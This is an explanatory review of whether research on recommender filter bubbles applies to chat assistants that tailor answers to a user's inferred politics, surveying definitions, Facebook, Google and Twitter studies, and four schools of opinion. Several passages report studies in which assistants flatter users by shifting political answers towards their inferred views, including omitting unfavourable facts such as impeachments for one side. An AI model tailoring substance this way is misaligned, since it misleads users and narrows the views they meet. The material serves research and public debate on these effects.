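# Do findings on filter bubbles carry over to chat assistants that tailor answers to a user's inferred views?

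## Filter bubbles, exposure diversity and the two kinds of system

A filter bubble forms when an online system uses what it has learned about a person to choose what to show them, and they see fewer viewpoints as a result. Eli Pariser, an American political activist, introduced the term in 2011, mainly with Google's search results and Facebook's news feed in mind. Researchers have since tested the idea on search engines, news feeds and video sites, with mixed results.

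The systems they tested are recommenders. A recommender starts from a stock of existing items, such as articles, posts or videos, estimates which of them a particular user is likely to want, and puts those at the top. Somebody else made the items. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, composes its own text. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce new writing, and it answers whatever the user typed. (Many assistants also search the web first, and then they select sources as well, but what the user reads is still the composed answer.)

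People ask assistants about politics too. An assistant can pick up a user's views from the wording of a question, earlier messages or memory, and then fit its answer to those views. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes how AI companies are now heavily promoting memory, the feature that carries information from old conversations into new ones. This seems to be Pariser's worry in a new product, and in Semafor's *Eli Pariser on the end of the feed* (2026) he presented a report on news consumption once AI takes over. Whether the older findings carry over depends first on what they were about, which is less settled than the fame of the term "filter bubble" suggests.

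### Where the idea came from

The worry about filter bubbles predates the term. In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) started from consumers' growing power to filter what they see. He used the phrase "the Daily Me", from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, for a news package whose reader has picked every component in advance. Sunstein argued that, unlike such a package, city newspapers and the evening news had shown people topics and opinions they had not asked for and had given millions of people the same stories to talk about. He thought a diverse democracy needed both.

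Sunstein's other concern was group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way tend to become more extreme after discussing a question among themselves. In one of his examples, moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after talking to each other. He gave two explanations. Members of such a group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they shift towards the dominant position because they want the others to think well of them. He still saw some value in like-minded enclaves, since they let views develop that a wider public would have drowned out, as long as members did not cut themselves off from competing views for long.

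In Sunstein's essay, people do the filtering themselves, whereas Pariser attributed the filtering to software. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which the filters of Google, Facebook and Yahoo News construct for each user, mostly out of sight. He got the idea from a Google blog post announcing that the company now personalised search for everyone.

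Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, reprints the story that opens Pariser's book. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. Only one had links about the spill on her first page of results; the other had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. The story is evidence that two people can get different results, but it does not establish that either woman saw a narrower range of views than an unpersonalised page would have given her. Politics probably did not explain the difference, since both were educated, left-leaning women from the Northeast.

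The book itself uses "filter bubble" in more than one sense. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, identify several separate worries in it: that personalisation indoctrinates people with their own ideas, that it reduces chance discoveries, that it amplifies confirmation bias, and that sex and gossip get through the filter most easily. A system could have any one of these effects without the others.

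### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

Journalists and many scholars use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, but the two differ in their cause. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, for whatever reason. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, treats a filter bubble as the special case produced mainly by ranking algorithms, without the person's active choice. The review takes its definition of an echo chamber from Jamieson and Cappella, who wrote of "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. Somebody who reads one partisan newspaper and then watches the BBC hears one side magnified but also hears rebuttals, and so is not in an echo chamber. For this reason, nobody can diagnose an echo chamber from a single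 platform's data.

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them, and it can help build an echo chamber. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-selected personalisation, where people choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalisation, where an algorithm chooses without any deliberate decision by the user. A conservative who subscribes to three conservative newsletters has self-selected. If the same person's feed fills up with conservative posts after a few idle clicks, the algorithm has pre-selected those posts, but it learned from the person's clicks, which is why the two kinds are so hard to separate in practice.

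People can also prefer content they agree with without avoiding content they disagree with. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, cite a finding that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. Presumably they did not go there to be persuaded, but they were still exposed to its coverage.

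Some definitions leave out the algorithm. Bruns defines echo chambers and filter bubbles as group behaviour. An echo chamber forms when participants prefer to connect with each other, by friending or following, and a filter bubble forms when they prefer to communicate with each other, by commenting or mentioning. On that definition, one person alone with a chat assistant cannot be in a filter bubble because there is no group. This settles the question about assistants by definition, whereas a definition that keeps personalisation as the cause leaves it open to investigation.

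A filter bubble is supposed to reduce exposure diversity, the range of viewpoints or sources that a system shows a person. This differs from the range that is available and from what the person goes on to read. *Exposure diversity as a design principle* discusses recommenders that would deliberately widen what people see. Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* lists sources, viewpoints, topics and formats among the things that can vary. A system can easily vary one without varying another, for example by showing a reader ten newspapers that all oppose rent control.

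### What the studies measured

Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022) wanted a testable definition. In *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, they define a technological filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time" that results from the choices of those involved in making the recommendations. The diversity can be of any kind, political or otherwise.

This definition excludes several cases. It concerns recommendations, so a user who ignores half of a balanced feed is not in a bubble. It requires a decrease over time, so a feed that is lopsided from the first day and stays that way does not count, and a researcher needs at least two measurements. The causal clause excludes a feed that narrows only because an election has crowded out all other news. But the definition counts every kind of diversity, so a feed that drops cookery and keeps its full political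 range would qualify. It also compares a user's recommendations with that user's earlier ones, whereas most people who worry about filter bubbles want to compare them with what the same person would have seen if the system had known nothing about them.

Four years later Albert and colleagues, a team that included two of the people behind the 2022 definition, reviewed the empirical literature to find out what researchers had actually been measuring. Their search found 961 papers, and 116 remained after screening. They coded 40 of these in detail, stopping when further papers added nothing new to their scheme. They chose many of the 40 for contrast, so the sample doesn't show how common each approach is. But the scheme is useful, and it includes three recurring meanings of "filter bubble".

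What they call the algorithmic exposure bubble is a narrowing of the system's output. Their model case is a 2023 study by Michiels and co-authors, which measured the topical and political diversity of recommendations on two news websites. The user-behaviour-narrowing bubble is a narrowing of what people click, watch or read. The preference-reinforcement bubble is a hardening or shift in people's tastes or opinions. Every study of this last kind in the sample modelled a repeated exchange between user and system. Some studies measured more than one kind of bubble.

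Exposure, behaviour and opinions need not change together. If a feed goes from an even mix to nine posts in ten from one side, but the reader seeks out the other side's posts and reads as many as before, exposure has narrowed but behaviour has not. Another reader might have a balanced feed and click only on posts from one side, which is selective exposure that the algorithm did not cause. A person can also read one side for a year without changing their opinions. Stray and colleagues ask why what people see would be a problem if it does not influence them. They would drop the term "filter bubble" and have researchers measure what the system shows, what users engage with and what users think, along with the causal links between these.

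Filter bubbles and echo chambers are also hardest to tell apart in cases of preference reinforcement, because both can make users' views firmer. Albert and colleagues call it a filter bubble when the recommender is the main driver and an echo chamber when the user is.

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, compared 129 studies and found that a study's method largely predicted its conclusion. Studies based on homophily, the tendency of like to connect with like, often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of the content people met across their wider media use tended to challenge it. A summary of the research can therefore fairly conclude either that filter bubbles exist or that they don't, depending on which studies it covers.

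Users of a chat assistant read nearly everything it shows them, whereas a feed may offer forty posts of which the user opens three. Because an assistant typically gives one answer, any mix of viewpoints has to appear within that answer.

### Two readers and two viewpoints

One more distinction causes confusion, which a small example can mostly clear up. In this example, two readers, A and B, see arguments for and against rent control. The first figure in each pair is the share of what a reader sees that argues for rent control, and the second is the share that argues against it.

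| Case | Reader A sees | Reader B sees | Range each reader meets | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50/50 | 50/50 | wide | the same |
| Split | 90/10 | 10/90 | narrow | far apart |
| Shared slant | 90/10 | 90/10 | narrow | the same |

(An even split is a convenient starting point here. On a question with a well-established answer, 50/50 would itself be a distortion.)

The table tracks two quantities. Within-user narrowing means that one person meets fewer viewpoints than they would without personalisation. Between-user similarity is the degree to which different people who ask about the same thing receive the same content. If personalisation turns the balanced case into the split one, it narrows what both readers see and makes their content less similar, which is how most people picture a filter bubble. In the shared slant, each reader sees as few opposing arguments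 as reader A does in the split, but both readers see the same content. A and B therefore have the common experience that Sunstein requires, but hardly any of the contact with the other side that he also requires.

"Homogenising" can mean that one person's reading becomes more uniform, or that different people's reading becomes more alike. The split is homogenising only in the first sense, while the shared slant is homogenising in both. Moving two readers from the split to the balanced case is homogenising only in the second sense, and most people would call that an improvement. A researcher who measures only how much readers differ cannot tell the shared slant from the balanced case, and one who measures only each reader's range cannot tell the shared slant from the split.

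Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulated users choosing items with and without recommendations, and found that recommendations made each user's consumption more varied but made users more alike. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measured these two effects separately in a simulation of 1,000 users who each consumed one item in each of 100 rounds. Items differed in quality and genre, and users preferred genres close to their own taste. Recommenders that learned from past consumption again made users more alike, but the variety of each user's consumption hardly changed on average.

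The mechanism is a feedback loop. More users have tastes near the middle, so they consume more of the items there, and the recommender then favours those items, which increases their consumption further. Users with unusual tastes drift towards the centre but on the whole don't sample more widely. The result also held when tastes clustered around two peaks, which is closer to a two-party electorate, though a genre in a simulation is still very different from a political viewpoint.

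Anwar and colleagues define the strength of a filter bubble as the spread between users divided by the spread within each user's consumption. In the table above, that ratio is correctly zero for the balanced case, but it is also zero for the shared slant, where each reader gets nine arguments in ten from the same side. Their separate measure of homogeneity is highest for the shared slant, but anyone who reads only the filter bubble figure will miss the slant.

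The percentages also don't show the cause. The split could come from personalisation, or from two readers who each looked for their own side. The shared slant could come from personalisation if A and B both favour rent control and the system has adapted to that. It could equally come from a system that doesn't personalise and gives everybody the same lopsided page. Something similar has come up with search engines. According to Bruns, in *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, researchers came to see uniform results, with a few large sources on top for everyone, as a more serious limitation than any variation between users.

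A chat assistant could produce either of the narrow patterns. If it tailors its answers to the views it infers A and B hold, and they disagree, the result tends towards the split. If it has a slant of its own and gives both of them the same answer, the result is the shared slant. By definition, the shared slant is not a filter bubble, because nothing is personalised, but reader A sees one opposing argument in ten in both cases.

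## Four answers to the question

Writers on chat assistants disagree about which of these patterns to expect and whether research on recommenders helps predict them. Their answers fall into four groups. Few of these writers argue premise by premise, so each numbered list is a reconstruction, with italics marking the premise the argument most depends on.

### The bubble carries over and tightens

Some expect an assistant to do what people feared recommenders would do, only more thoroughly:

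1. Assistants can infer a user's politics without being told.
2. They adjust political answers towards those inferred views, even when nobody has instructed them to.
3. *An assistant writes the explanation itself, so the adjustment can affect which facts appear, how confidently the answer states them and what conclusion it reaches.*
4. Users like agreeable answers and come back for more, which gives companies a reason to keep supplying them.
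5. Users take the answer for a neutral summary, so they don't look for what it left out.

It would follow that people who rely on an assistant meet fewer opposing views than people who rely on a feed.

In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told an early ChatGPT model which party a user supported, asked it about politicians and news outlets, and generally got warmer descriptions of the user's own side. Lazovich concluded that personalised language models carry the same risks as personalised search and social media. This supports the view that filter-bubble findings carry over to chat assistants, but not the view that the bubble tightens. It also doesn't show whether a model would infer a user's politics, because Lazovich stated them outright. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) used simulated users who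 never stated their ideology, and found that ChatGPT and Grok still adjusted to it.

An assistant may not need a profile of users to narrow what they see. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Should AI Disagree with You?*, one speaker pointed out that a system built to find the most relevant material can return whichever part of a debate best fits what the user already believed. In that case, the narrowing comes partly from the user's own choice of words.

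The premise about writing the explanation comes from Gârbacea (2026), who favours personalisation. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, she objects that current training fits models to an average user who doesn't exist. But she accepts that personalised models could speed up filter bubbles more than recommenders do, because they mediate "information processing, analysis, and synthesis" as well as the discovery of content. She thinks the risk is manageable if style and tone vary between users, factual accuracy stays the same for everyone, and value-laden topics get extra safeguards.

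The hard cases fall between style and accuracy. In one pair of Lazovich's outputs, the description of Donald Trump for a Democrat mentioned his two impeachments and the description for a Republican did not. Omitting the impeachments makes no statement false, so a rule that requires only accuracy would allow it.

Someone with a lopsided feed can still open an article from the other side and read the case in its author's words, whereas an assistant usually paraphrases that case, if it gives it at all. Because of this difference, the argument could hold even if research found that feeds never narrowed anything. Without it, an assistant is one more recommender, and the mixed findings on other recommenders apply to it too.

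The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu take the argument furthest, in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*. They predict that each person will end up in a private bubble. Their example is an Ohio State football fan who reads articles that a model has generated for that fan alone. Two such fans on a feed would read at least some of the same articles, but when text costs almost nothing to produce, no company needs to reuse it. If their forecast is right, people will lose common ground with their own side as well as the other.

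The commercial premise has some experimental support. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more eager to return to the models that gave them. These findings concern conflicts between people, so applying them to politics is a further step. An opinion article in the Miami Herald does apply them to politics, and it answers the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by arguing that the business model is the problem, whatever the technology.

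Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University told a reporter that people who read an AI-generated summary think they are getting unbiased, fact-based answers (*AI echo chambers*, The Star, 2024).

### The fears about feeds outran the evidence

Others think that people who fear tailored chat assistants are about to repeat the mistake of worrying too much about filter bubbles. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded in 2016 that there was little evidence to justify worry about filter bubbles, and Bruns argued in 2019 that the idea distracted from the real causes of polarisation. Both works predate ChatGPT and neither extends its argument to assistants, so anyone who cites them against fears about assistants is extrapolating.

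Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, do take the step, in an essay about generative AI and elections. Their case, with some help from others, is roughly this:

1. Alarm about new media tends to run ahead of the effects, as it did with predictions that generative AI would upend the elections of 2024.
2. *People get political information from many places, so one agreeable source does not seal them in.*
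3. People check new claims against what they already believe and against how far they trust the source, and they rarely change their politics as a result.
4. Most people follow little political news in any form.
5. Developers know about sycophancy and are trying to reduce it.

The conclusion is that effects will probably be small, and that the burden of proof lies with those who expect large ones.

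Simon and Altay criticise as deterministic the fear that an assistant which always agrees will build an impenetrable echo chamber. They point to research on media use showing that even people who prefer agreeable content keep running into other views, both offline and by accident online. This answer works only while the assistant remains one source among several. In the surveys they cite, 5 per cent of people had used generative AI for the latest news in 2024 and 7 per cent in 2025, and Simon and Altay expect the figure to grow. People who ask an assistant instead of searching or visiting news sites lose some of the places where they used to come across other views by accident.

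Simon and Altay suggest that an AI companion is more likely to match its user's views than to change them, so they do not claim that assistants won't tailor their answers. They compare this to couples, who seldom convert each other and mostly pair up with someone who already agrees with them. An assistant that matched its user would reinforce existing views. Simon and Altay grant that this could be a problem, but say it is already very common in social life.

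So they could accept that assistants tailor answers a good deal and still expect the tailoring to change little. None of these authors makes the bolder claim that assistants will narrow people's exposure only slightly because recommenders did. That would be a weak inference, since a system can rank articles fairly and still write slanted answers.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, and most people to keep consuming relatively little political news. This is less reassuring for people whose exposure is already narrow.

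The sceptics also focus on a different outcome. Simon and Altay mostly ask whether AI changes votes and election results, but a person can meet far fewer viewpoints without voting any differently. On personalisation itself, they write that the democratic question is whether citizens keep their exposure to diverse viewpoints, which their opponents ask too. They are less confident about efforts to reduce sycophancy than about the rest, and write that it "remains to be seen" whether these will prevail over the commercial pressure to build engaging companions.

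### Assistants draw people towards the same answers

A third group thinks the comparison with feeds points the wrong way. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into diverging kinds, such as the printing press and social media, which drive people's pictures of the world apart, and converging kinds, such as American network television, which bring them together. He puts language models with television. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) combines his argument with that of the British philosopher Dan Williams:

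1. Companies train their models on very similar collections of text, so the models give similar answers to factual questions.
2. *Until a user supplies context, an assistant behaves much the same for everyone, and most users supply little.*
3. AI companies earn their money from accuracy, because a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, and it is hard to build one that is rigorous at work and partisan at home.
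4. Assistants answer doubts patiently and in private, so people can give up a mistaken belief without losing face.

On this view, assistants will partly undo the divergence that social media caused. Williams calls them "a technocratising force" because they shift influence from the public back to experts. Roper (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

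Matthews's main example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk said that she had tried to run people over. Users on X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company, whether she had, and it answered that she had not. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

The answer depends on how much context an assistant has. Matthews says that sycophancy concerns him most. He suspects that it affects a minority of users who have supplied a great deal of context, but says he doesn't know. Memory makes it harder to assume that only a minority is affected, because context now builds up without any effort by the user. CJR describes a study in which ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of its stored memories without an explicit instruction from the user. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the adjustment set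 in quickly within a conversation.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the main chatbots on simulated users and found that all of them nudged users away from extreme positions. This held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. If that is right, the chatbots' pull towards the middle is stronger than the effect of tailoring answers to the user's views. A reply in UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable".

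The premise about accuracy also conflicts with the claim that companies profit from agreeable answers. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. Vox acknowledges that a firm losing the business market might start optimising for engagement, as YouTube and Facebook do. CJR quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting a product that starts in the middle but that users can push a long way in either direction. People using such a product would converge if they left the settings alone and diverge if they changed them.

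Most of those who welcome convergence have reservations. Matthews offers language models only "one cheer" and acknowledges the faults of the television era. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the American sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts, and he considers the consensus they produced limited and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging racial segregation on buses. Vox adds that a shared picture of reality can make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect, and that an authoritarian government could dictate its contents.

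Others expect the same convergence and fear it. Andrew Peterson, in *How AI Is Narrowing Our View of the World*, warns of "knowledge collapse", in which people come to depend on generative AI and the range of rarer ideas and facts shrinks. His evidence is a simulation, in which the harm is smaller if people are aware of what they might be missing. Unlike Matthews, Peterson treats the research on feeds as a useful analogy, since it describes other ways a public can end up with a distorted picture. Gârbacea, who shares some of his worry, thinks that training on averaged preferences suppresses the diversity of viewpoints, so too little personalisation is also a risk.

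The two camps could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the results are good, partly because they have different questions in mind. Matthews writes mostly about fact-checking, where one answer may be correct and it is good if everybody hears it. The shared slant arises with a different sort of question, such as whether rent control is a good policy, if millions of people get the same one-sided answer.

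### The old studies measured something else

The last answer is that nobody can say yet. It has no obvious champion. The argument has to be put together from separate works, none of which makes all of it:

1. Studies of recommenders measured several different things under the name "filter bubble".
2. An assistant produces a single text instead of a list.
3. *Measures of the mix on a list have no agreed counterpart for composed text.*
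4. Few studies have tested assistants directly.

If so, the record on feeds supports neither alarm nor reassurance.

The argument starts from Albert and colleagues' review, which separated exposure, behaviour and opinions. Composed text is harder to measure than a feed. A researcher can count how many of a feed's forty articles oppose rent control, but an assistant's answer might give three paragraphs to the case for it and half a sentence to the case against, or might state the case against fully and then rebut it. There is no agreed way to convert either answer into a number comparable with the feed's count.

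Few studies have directly tested whether findings on filter bubbles carry over to chat assistants. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) wrote in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that decades of work had examined whether ordinary search increases selective exposure, but little was known about conversational search. In April 2026, CJR wrote that no study had directly tested how personalisation features affect the presentation of news and news sources. Bisbee and colleagues had narrowed that gap a month earlier, reporting that chatbots recommended different news sources to users with different inferred views. However, they mainly tested adaptation during a conversation, while CJR was writing about features such as memory.

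This caution applies less to the old experiments on how slanted content affects readers' opinions, because their results depend less on whether an algorithm selected the text or wrote it. Even if the old studies can't settle the question, new ones might.

### Five points in dispute

The four positions part on five questions, and the same finding can hurt more than one of them.

1. Do recommenders narrow what people see? The sceptics need the answer to be "not much", because their case rests partly on precedent. Those who expect a tighter bubble would like a yes but can manage without it.
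2. Do assistants tailor political answers in ordinary use? This is the most direct clash. The tighter bubble requires tailoring that changes the substance of answers for people who never asked for it, while convergence requires that such tailoring be rare or weak.
3. Does tailored or agreeable content change minds? The sceptics doubt it, which puts them at odds with both the pessimists and the optimists: assistants can't draw people towards expert opinion unless people change their minds when an assistant disagrees with them.
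4. Do assistants make what different people read more alike? Matthews and Peterson both expect so, and differ over whether it is good news. Bergstrom and Ogbunu expect the opposite.
5. Do the methods for studying recommenders work on assistants? If they do, the case for suspending judgement lasts only until somebody has done the studies. If they don't, a finding that assistants narrow exposure less than feeds, or more, may reflect nothing except the way researchers counted.

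## Do news feeds and search engines narrow what people see?

To test whether a feed or search engine narrows what people see, researchers ideally need records of what the system could have shown someone, what it did show, and what the person opened. Platforms hold the first two but rarely share them, so many outside researchers have had to rely on the third, which depends on both what the system showed and what the reader chose.

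### What people read, by the route they took

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied records of this third kind, the browsing histories of 1.2 million Americans who used the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, between March and May 2013. They kept only the 50,383 people (4 per cent) who had read at least ten serious news articles and two opinion pieces in those three months.

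They scored each of 100 news outlets by its conservative share, the estimated fraction of its readers who had voted Republican at the last presidential election. The BBC scored 0.30 and Fox News 0.59. A user's position is the typical score of the outlets they read, and segregation is the expected distance between two users picked at random. (Formally, it is the square root of the average squared difference, which in their model equals √2 times the standard deviation of users' positions.) Overall segregation came to 0.11, about the distance between ABC News and Fox News, but it depended on how readers had reached an article:

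| Route to the article | Segregation, news reporting | Segregation, opinion |
|---|---|---|
| News aggregator (Google News) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Direct visit to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Two people who found their opinion pieces through search were therefore further apart than two who went straight to a newspaper's site. Yet readers also saw more from the other side through search and social media than through direct visits. Both can happen at once. For example, a liberal who normally reads one mildly liberal newspaper might find several strongly liberal blogs and one conservative column through search. Her average moves left, away from the conservatives, but she has also read something from the right for the first time that month. In the terms used earlier, between-user similarity fell while the range each user met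 grew.

That range was already small. Most users (78 per cent) got the majority of their news from a single publication. Readers away from the political centre got fewer than 5 per cent of their partisan articles from the opposing side. Direct visits made up 79 per cent of news reading and 67 per cent of opinion reading, so only a minority of reading came through routes where an algorithm might have filtered it.

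Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that the browsing logs do not separate the system's effect from the user's. People who use search might end up reading politically different news because the engine personalises its results, because they type different queries, such as "obamacare" instead of "health care reform", or because they choose different links from identical results. On social media, the differences might also arise because people's friends resemble them.

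A later analysis of browsing records, *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), looked instead at news outlets' audiences. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the variance in the positions of an outlet's visitors averaged 2.92 when they arrived without Google and 3.59 when they arrived through it. Visitors from Google were thus more politically mixed, though again either Google's ranking or users' queries could explain the difference.

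### Ranking and choice on Facebook

Researchers at Facebook could see all three kinds of record. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, tracked news stories from the people who posted them to the people who clicked on them. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave a political leaning in their profiles, and 226,000 links to "hard" news such as politics and world affairs, over six months from July 2014. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, and called it cross-cutting for a given user if it leaned the opposite way from that user.

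| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of stories from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of stories from the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction from Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Relative reduction from the user's own clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows are on a different scale from the first two. Ranking made a cross-cutting story 8 per cent less likely than an agreeable one to reach a liberal's screen, which would lower the cross-cutting share of a liberal's news from 24 per cent to between 22 and 23. For liberals, having liberal friends mattered far more than ranking. The summary that *Science* printed with the article gives reductions of about 15 per cent from ranking and 70 per cent from clicks, which do not match the article's own figures. AFP (2015) reported that, across all users, 28.9 per cent of the hard news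 that appeared in feeds was cross-cutting, against 24.9 per cent of the hard news that people clicked on.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. This is true for conservatives, but for liberals, the ranking algorithm removed slightly more opposing content than their own choices about what to click.

This design separates ranking from choice better than browsing logs can, but only at a single moment. Facebook ranked stories partly by what a user had clicked on before, so the ranking reflected some earlier choices. It also suggested whom to befriend, and so helped shape the friend network. Messing, a co-author, later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the study's conclusion had ignored these friend recommendations. The sample was also unusual. In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse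 news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers reported that only 25 per cent of active American adults on Facebook gave an identifiable political leaning, and that those who did logged in more often than the rest.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise without that restriction, using aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news users could have seen, the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they engaged with. Their segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives get their news from all the same places, to 1, when the two groups have no sources in common. Segregation was high and rose at each stage. They also found a substantial body of news that only conservatives consumed, with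 no liberal equivalent. It contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checking partners had identified as misinformation.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking caused any of the rise. Messing (2023), in a letter to *Science* titled *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, argued that the answer depended on how the researchers scored the links. If they give a newspaper's whole website one score, a conservative who shares its conservative columnist and a liberal who shares its liberal one appear to be reading the same thing. Segregation rose after ranking when links were scored by website. When each page was scored separately, segregation was much higher throughout, and ranking made no meaningful difference.

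González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this overall figure concealed opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news that came from other users and from pages, which are the public profiles of organisations, and greatly reduced it in news from Facebook groups. They added that the cluster of uniformly conservative audiences grew after ranking under either method of scoring. So Messing could be right about the average, and his critics right that ranking narrowed some parts of the feed. (Both sides also claimed support from a 2020 experiment that gave some users a chronological feed.)

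In his longer post, Messing reads the 2020 data as showing that ranking gave both liberals and conservatives more liberal content. This would widen the range of views conservatives saw and narrow the range liberals saw, whereas a filter bubble should narrow both. Messing suspects that Facebook removed or demoted more conservative posts than liberal ones for breaking its rules. If many of those posts were false, it's debatable whether losing them counts as losing a viewpoint.

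### Feeds with the ranking switched off

Researchers can also compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. If the user follows the same accounts in both, differences between the feeds come from the system, at least in the short run.

The largest comparison of this kind randomly assigned about two million Twitter users to a reverse-chronological feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. If users of every leaning saw this advantage, the result would be closer to a slant shared by all users than to a filter bubble.

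*Rabble-Rousers* uses data from researchers who collected both feeds from the same Twitter users at the same time. This design separates the system's effect from the user's unusually well. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts attacking the other political side, though users did not necessarily say they preferred such posts. A post attacking conservatives may be the only thing a liberal sees about conservatives that day, and it's unclear whether that should count as contact with an opposing view.

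According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) found that the ranked feed favoured conservative content and put political activists ahead of traditional news outlets. The paper also estimates that, with a chronological feed containing only accounts they had already retweeted, users would engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly over those accounts. Ranking concentrated their attention on the accounts that similar users favoured. This concentration is closer to Pariser's mechanism than a platform-wide bias is, although the accounts may not differ in viewpoint.

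Ranking can also change how much of a feed is political. In January 2018 Facebook demoted posts from pages in favour of personal and conversational ones. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a time-series model to estimate what feeds would have contained without the change. The volume of political posts barely changed, but they made up a larger share of the feed. Because Facebook made the change on a known date, the estimate isolates the effect of ranking reasonably well. It doesn't show whether the political posts came from a wider or narrower range of opinion.

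### Search results shown and results followed

A search engine differs from a feed in that the user starts by asking for something. To find out how much this matters, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, ran a field audit, a test that records what real people's own accounts show them. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each Google results page as it appeared. The researchers collected 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 American elections, and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. (Northeastern University gives slightly smaller samples, of 275 and 418 people, for the published version.)

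They scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), and gave more weight to links near the top of the page. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat. In 2018 the gap was 0.062 in the results Google showed, 0.106 in the results people followed and 0.206 in all the news they visited. In 2020 the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* are 0.026 apart on this scale.

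Much of the small gap in results came from what people typed. In 2020, for instance, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of queries. Even after that adjustment, people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news than people under 25. Google may have treated them differently, or the measure of wording may have missed something about their searches.

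The audit separates what Google showed people from what they chose to open. It shows less about how Google arrived at those results, because Robertson and colleagues did not rerun the same queries from a blank account. They argue against a filter bubble on the grounds that little partisan difference remained for personalisation to explain.

The gap between the parties would also be small if Google's results had the same slant for everyone, and earlier audits found that Google mostly returned the same mainstream national outlets. Messing's objection to scoring whole websites also applies here, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences between articles on the same site.

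Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, included an unpersonalised comparison, which Robertson and colleagues lacked. They ran a persona audit of the German edition of Google News, using a small number of artificial accounts that posed as different kinds of users. One study tested explicit personalisation, where the user states preferences, and the other tested implicit personalisation, where Google infers them from browsing. Implicit personalisation had small effects on the diversity of content, but they found no other support for a filter bubble. They also found that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that attracted many readers.

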